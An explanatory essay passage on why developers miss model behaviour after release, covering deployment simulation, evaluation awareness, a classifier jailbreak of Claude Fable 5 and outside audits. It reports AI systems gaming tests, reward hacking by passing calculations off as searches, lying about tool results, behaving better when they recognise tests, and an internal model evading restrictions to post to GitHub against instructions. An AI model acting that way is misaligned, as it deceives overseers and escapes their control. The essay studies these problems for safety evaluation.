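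More testers could invent some new uses, and a small trial would reveal others, but neither can fully imitate a year in which millions of people learn from each other what a chatbot is good for. The scale explanation is strongest here, although time matters as much as the number of users. But once a new use has begun, a developer can sample it before each update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before May 2025. It also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of its release tests. OpenAI therefore had chances to notice the change in use sooner.

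Opacity has a larger role in new uses than in rare or long conversations. A developer who has no examples of a use needs some other reason to expect good behavior, as with the calendar program that nobody had tested on the year 2100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A theory that predicted how training carries over to unfamiliar requests would help give developers such a reason, even if it did not describe the model's circuits.

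### Abilities that users discover

Users can also discover abilities that a model has had since its release, as researchers did with GPT-3's chain-of-thought reasoning. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer, without worked examples, on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already released. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, a harder set. The same words helped with logic problems, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, improved by similar amounts.

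A single tester could have noticed an effect this large in an afternoon, without millions of users. On 20 MultiArith problems, the model would have solved about 4 without the added words and 16 with them. A random sample of ordinary conversations would probably have been less useful, because someone would have had to find similar questions asked both ways and compare the answers. Public access helped because it let more people try ideas.

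A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do more computation in a long answer than in a short one. Someone could have guessed from this that written steps would help. Predicting a gain of 61 percentage points would have been much harder, though a good theory of the model might have made it possible.

### The weakness in Claude Fable 5's safeguards

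People who attack a model choose inputs that ordinary users rarely enter, so a sample of everyday conversations, however large, is a poor guide to what attackers will find.

Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved partners. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When they detect one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which Anthropic published with the release on June 9, also reports that outsiders found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Anthropic warned that it probably could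 not prevent such jailbreaks completely and said it aimed to make them slow and costly.

Three days later, the model was unavailable. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of Amazon's report and then, on June 12, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

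The UK institute had extended a jailbreak in two more days of testing, but it was unclear from early press reports whether this had led to the order. SiliconANGLE (2026) also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally called the US Treasury secretary and other officials about his researchers' findings. Anthropic's later account, written after it had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, points to Amazon's report as the cause.

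Anthropic disputed that the weakness was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but other researchers can check a comparison with public models more easily than a general assurance of safety.

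Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model had become more restricted in coding and would not answer basic biology questions.

Only part of this surprised Anthropic after release. The company had predicted that people would find jailbreaks, although it did not know about this one. It apparently did not expect a narrow jailbreak to lead a government to restrict the model.

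More testers might well have found the weakness before release. The people who found it worked for a large company that was already one of Anthropic's cybersecurity partners, so they were the kind of experts a developer can recruit in advance. The bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks, but that is weak evidence about how many narrow ones remained. This supports thin testing as an explanation for why Anthropic missed this weakness.

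It is less plausible that more testers could have found every such weakness. Attackers can study the finished safeguards, share what works and try again after each repair. Developers can automate part of the search. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and still planned to continue after release. Scale is therefore a better explanation for the continued success of attacks than for Amazon's success in June. The number of skilled people trying different approaches is the relevant measure of scale here, since a hundred million ordinary users might never find the weaknesses that a few specialists find.

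Scale alone does not explain why there was a weakness to find. Amodei argues that developers who could read a model's mechanisms might be able to block all jailbreaks, and his argument applies well here. But even with that understanding, developers would still have had to decide which requests to block. Many cybersecurity requests are ambiguous, since defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Anthropic already blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A wider margin might have stopped Amazon's technique from the start, but it would also have blocked more legitimate requests from programmers and security staff.

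## Would more realistic tests have caught the surprises?

Nobody ran the tests that might have caught most of these surprises, so whether they would have worked is a matter of judgment. The closest thing to a direct experiment is OpenAI's June 2026 study of deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with four of the company's models, used the replies to forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

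### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. **Forecast.** The researchers add any new kinds to their list and have another model count how often each kind occurs. From then on they leave the grading instructions unchanged.
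5. **Check.** After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

An ordinary test set gives a failure rate on prompts that somebody chose, and nobody knows how that rate relates to the rate in everyday use. A random sample of conversations avoids this problem, provided people use the new model much as they used the old one. The number of cases of a misbehavior that the developer can expect to notice is then

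n × r × d,

where n is the number of simulated replies, r is how often the model misbehaves in that way, and d is the share of cases that the audit recognizes. With 200,000 replies, a rate of 10 in 100,000 and an audit that recognizes half the cases, the developer would notice about ten. Spending more on computing raises n, and a better audit raises d. Neither requires anyone to guess which situation will bring out the fault.

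The study covered the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded enterprise accounts, other companies' software built on the models, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary consumer chat. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

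The researchers studied the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 results are therefore a fair blind test of the method, but they don't show what OpenAI knew on launch day.

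### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test set called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Williams and colleagues first compared how well this set and simulation predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent).

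The two methods differed in only five of those 13 cases, and simulation was right in all five. Three of those five concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts on that subject, so the test set could not show a change in either direction. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two. These numbers are small, but they all favor simulation.

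Forecasting the actual rates was harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much worse than that:

| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
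| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation showed calculator hacking almost disappearing, but the behavior tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It scored better on 11 of the 20, but its average score was slightly worse. Many of the rates hardly changed between the two models, so the assumption of no change was hard to beat. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was more accurate for 8 of 11 kinds. That advantage is of limited use because a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

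In 6 of 9 categories, simulation also beat the rates the team estimated from Challenging Prompts. The team found two mistakes in its calculations after seeing the outcomes, and correcting them made the method look worse. Williams and colleagues say the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmation, even though it barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

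All these comparisons use the same grader before and after release. If the grader misses half the cases of some misbehavior, it will miss about half both times, so the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low.

To find out where the errors came from, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages then matched real use exactly, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and the researchers suspect the main reason was that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

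OpenAI could see from the simulation that the rate of lying about tools would roughly triple. It did this without understanding the model's circuits, by having the model answer ordinary messages and counting the lies. This counts against the strong opacity view, which holds that developers cannot foresee such changes until they understand their models. It supports the thin-testing view, because OpenAI already had the conversations it needed for the test.

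### Calculator hacking and the goblins

GPT-5.1's calculator hacking is the only case in the study where simulation could have prevented a real surprise. The model did arithmetic in its browser and passed it off as searches, which Williams and colleagues class as reward hacking. A user who got the right answer would have had little reason to complain.

OpenAI had no test for this behavior because nobody had thought of it. But it turned up in everyday conversations often enough that a feasible sample would contain many examples. The old conversations didn't need to contain any examples, because the new model wrote the replies. An auditor who could see the model's reasoning and tool use could then notice that the "search" was a calculation.

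The evidence is still one behavior examined in retrospect, and the bad forecast for GPT-5.4 raises another doubt. If calculator hacking had first appeared in that model, 200,000 simulated replies would have contained only three or four cases, at the simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000. When Williams and colleagues calculated what their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out, they assumed it would reliably catch a new behavior only if the sample contained at least ten cases. A simulated test of that size might therefore have missed a behavior that occurred in 35 of every 100,000 replies to real users. A larger sample won't necessarily help if the simulated browser doesn't work like the real one.

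OpenAI's goblins show that an audit of real traffic can also miss behavior it isn't designed to look for. The study by Williams and colleagues covers the months when goblins spread through ChatGPT's answers, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment they report from ChatGPT traffic in those releases. Their audit looked for misaligned behavior, and a fondness for goblins isn't misaligned, so d in the formula was close to zero even though n was large.

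This gap would be easy to close. OpenAI notes that the method could measure any property of a model's replies. Replaying a conversation gives the developer an old and a new reply to the same message. A program could then list the words the new model uses much more often, and "goblin" would probably have stood out on that list.

### When a model recognizes a test

Running more tests makes a result more precise, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its tests. If it fails at rate r₁ when it recognizes a test and at rate r₂ otherwise, the measured failure rate will approach

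a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

Suppose a model fails 5 percent of the time in ordinary use but 1 percent of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of about 1.04 percent. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would shrink the margin of error from about 0.6 percentage points to about 0.06, but this would only make the developer more confident in a figure that is about a fifth of the rate in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is therefore a problem for the simplest version of the thin-testing view, in which more time for the same tests would be enough.

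Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it.

| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Remarks about an alignment test | Metagaming |
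|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against its developers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

The first column overstates the practical problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question while doing the task. The clues that gave tests away were often crude, such as exam-style questions. The cases where models mistook real use for a test came mostly from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

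Simulated conversations were about as hard to identify as real ones, which is the best argument for the method. But this comparison replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations with GPT-5.2. Before a real release, a new model would continue conversations in which an older model had written the earlier replies, and the comparison doesn't show whether the new model would notice that it hadn't written them.

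Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, provides some evidence that it does. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports from the system card that the model often recognized when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed internal signs of this awareness by altering the model's activations. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested then fell from about 80 percent to between 0 and 40 percent, while misaligned behavior rose from 0 percent to between 1 and 9 percent.

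The model therefore seems to have earned its clean record partly because it recognized the tests. The increase was small, and altering activations can disturb a model in other ways, so losing awareness of being tested may not explain all of it. Still, the experiment is some of the better evidence for the opacity view, because researchers who could only read transcripts could not have run it and would have had more reason to trust the original score.

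Later work found that noticing a test does not always make models behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model misunderstands what the testers want.

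A small experiment from November 2026 fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 percent against 53). The line both announces the test and describes its purpose, which may be why it worked when Hsu and Arnesen's plain announcement did not. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

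Training can make models more aware that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes one long run of reinforcement learning in which the rate of this awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Developers could track such a rise during training, as long as models keep mentioning that they think they are being tested.

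More realistic tests might not have caught the surprises, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol remarked on being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized just as many and written about it less. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI warns in its system card against taking the drop as good news. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in the same model. An overview called *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case in which Anthropic's Mythos acted as though it knew about a test but did not mention this in its written reasoning.

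On December 3, 2026, OpenAI said in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarizes the statement. OpenAI treats fixed tests as one method among several, alongside deployment simulation, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits in which testers try to provoke misbehavior. This mix suggests that OpenAI does not expect longer runs of its existing tests to solve the problem.

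### Failures that old conversations do not contain

Deployment simulation can't find a failure that is too rare for the sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behavior at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day.

A new kind of misbehavior has to be more common to be discovered, because the audit may need several examples. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations. They could be 99.5 percent sure that the sample contained at least ten cases of a behavior if it occurred about once in 35,000 replies. At that rate, the expected number of cases was about 20. They found no new kind of misalignment, but many rarer kinds could have gone undetected.

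Given the study's results, scale can still explain why developers miss such rare behavior, but not why they miss common faults. Developers can detect rarer behavior by deliberately sampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces, or by forecasting rare failures from the probability that each test prompt elicits the behavior. Both methods require some idea of what to look for.

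Old conversations are also a poor guide to new abilities. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI cannot safely run an unreleased model on the real systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 repeating work that GPT-5.4 had originally done.

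At first, a judge model that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what the judge would get by guessing. But the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, as a model with new abilities is likely to do.

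OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not shown. In one case, researchers had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. It instead followed instructions in the public benchmark it was working on, which said to post results on GitHub, even though OpenAI had set up restrictions to keep it from reaching outside systems. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

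OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to improve this. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the ones they missed were minor. The company then restored limited access.

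These failures surprised OpenAI before any public release, so they are not strictly post-release surprises, but they are still useful evidence about the explanations. Scale in the sense of millions of users cannot be the reason, because a limited group of employees ran into the failures. Thin testing fits better, since the existing tests were meant for models that work for shorter periods, and the tests OpenAI later built from the incidents proved useful. But OpenAI had no earlier sessions of this kind to replay, so someone had to let the model work for a long time on realistic tasks, which differs little from cautious use.

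In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the AI blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, but rejected monitoring as a lasting solution for a model that will get around its instructions whenever it can. The objection is strong if the repairs dealt only with the situations OpenAI had seen. OpenAI reports no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but that is too short a time to tell whether the objection is right.

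Surprises before release can also affect outsiders, as in summer 2026, when an OpenAI model under test broke into another company's systems.

Another weakness of simulation is that the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to decide whether the model stated something it believed to be false. This works only while the reasoning is legible and reasonably complete. If models stop writing down what they are doing, d falls for the kinds of misbehavior that are hardest to see from the answers. Opacity matters more here than in the forecasts themselves, because developers can count what a model does without understanding it, but often need to know why it did something to decide whether it was deception.

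### What outsiders can check

Only a developer has a large, recent collection of conversations with its own models. Outside evaluators would therefore be at a disadvantage even with longer access, because they could test a new model for a month and still not know what people ask it.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, the best-known public substitute. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at a rate similar to that in real use, so an outsider with WildChat and a good enough audit might have found it too.

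WildChat was less accurate overall than OpenAI's recent conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using OpenAI's conversations. With WildChat, they correctly identified which of two models would do better in about 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The averages hide a large difference between kinds of misbehavior. Six kinds, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work, are closely connected with agents that carry out tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations involving such tasks. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Outsiders can therefore check ordinary chat fairly well, but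 they would struggle to check the long tasks in which OpenAI's internal model went wrong.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll could establish that WildChat was useful because they worked at OpenAI and could compare the results with real traffic. Outsiders could not have done this by themselves. Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for artificial test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement is striking, but both rankings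 may mainly reflect common, minor faults. Nobody has compared them with the other companies' private records, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models best because its conversations came from ChatGPT's users.

Other companies could publish the same comparison for their own models without releasing any conversations. They could also let outside evaluators work inside the company. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI, studying models during training, testing and internal use. Their access is limited, but OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo disclose the limits publicly.
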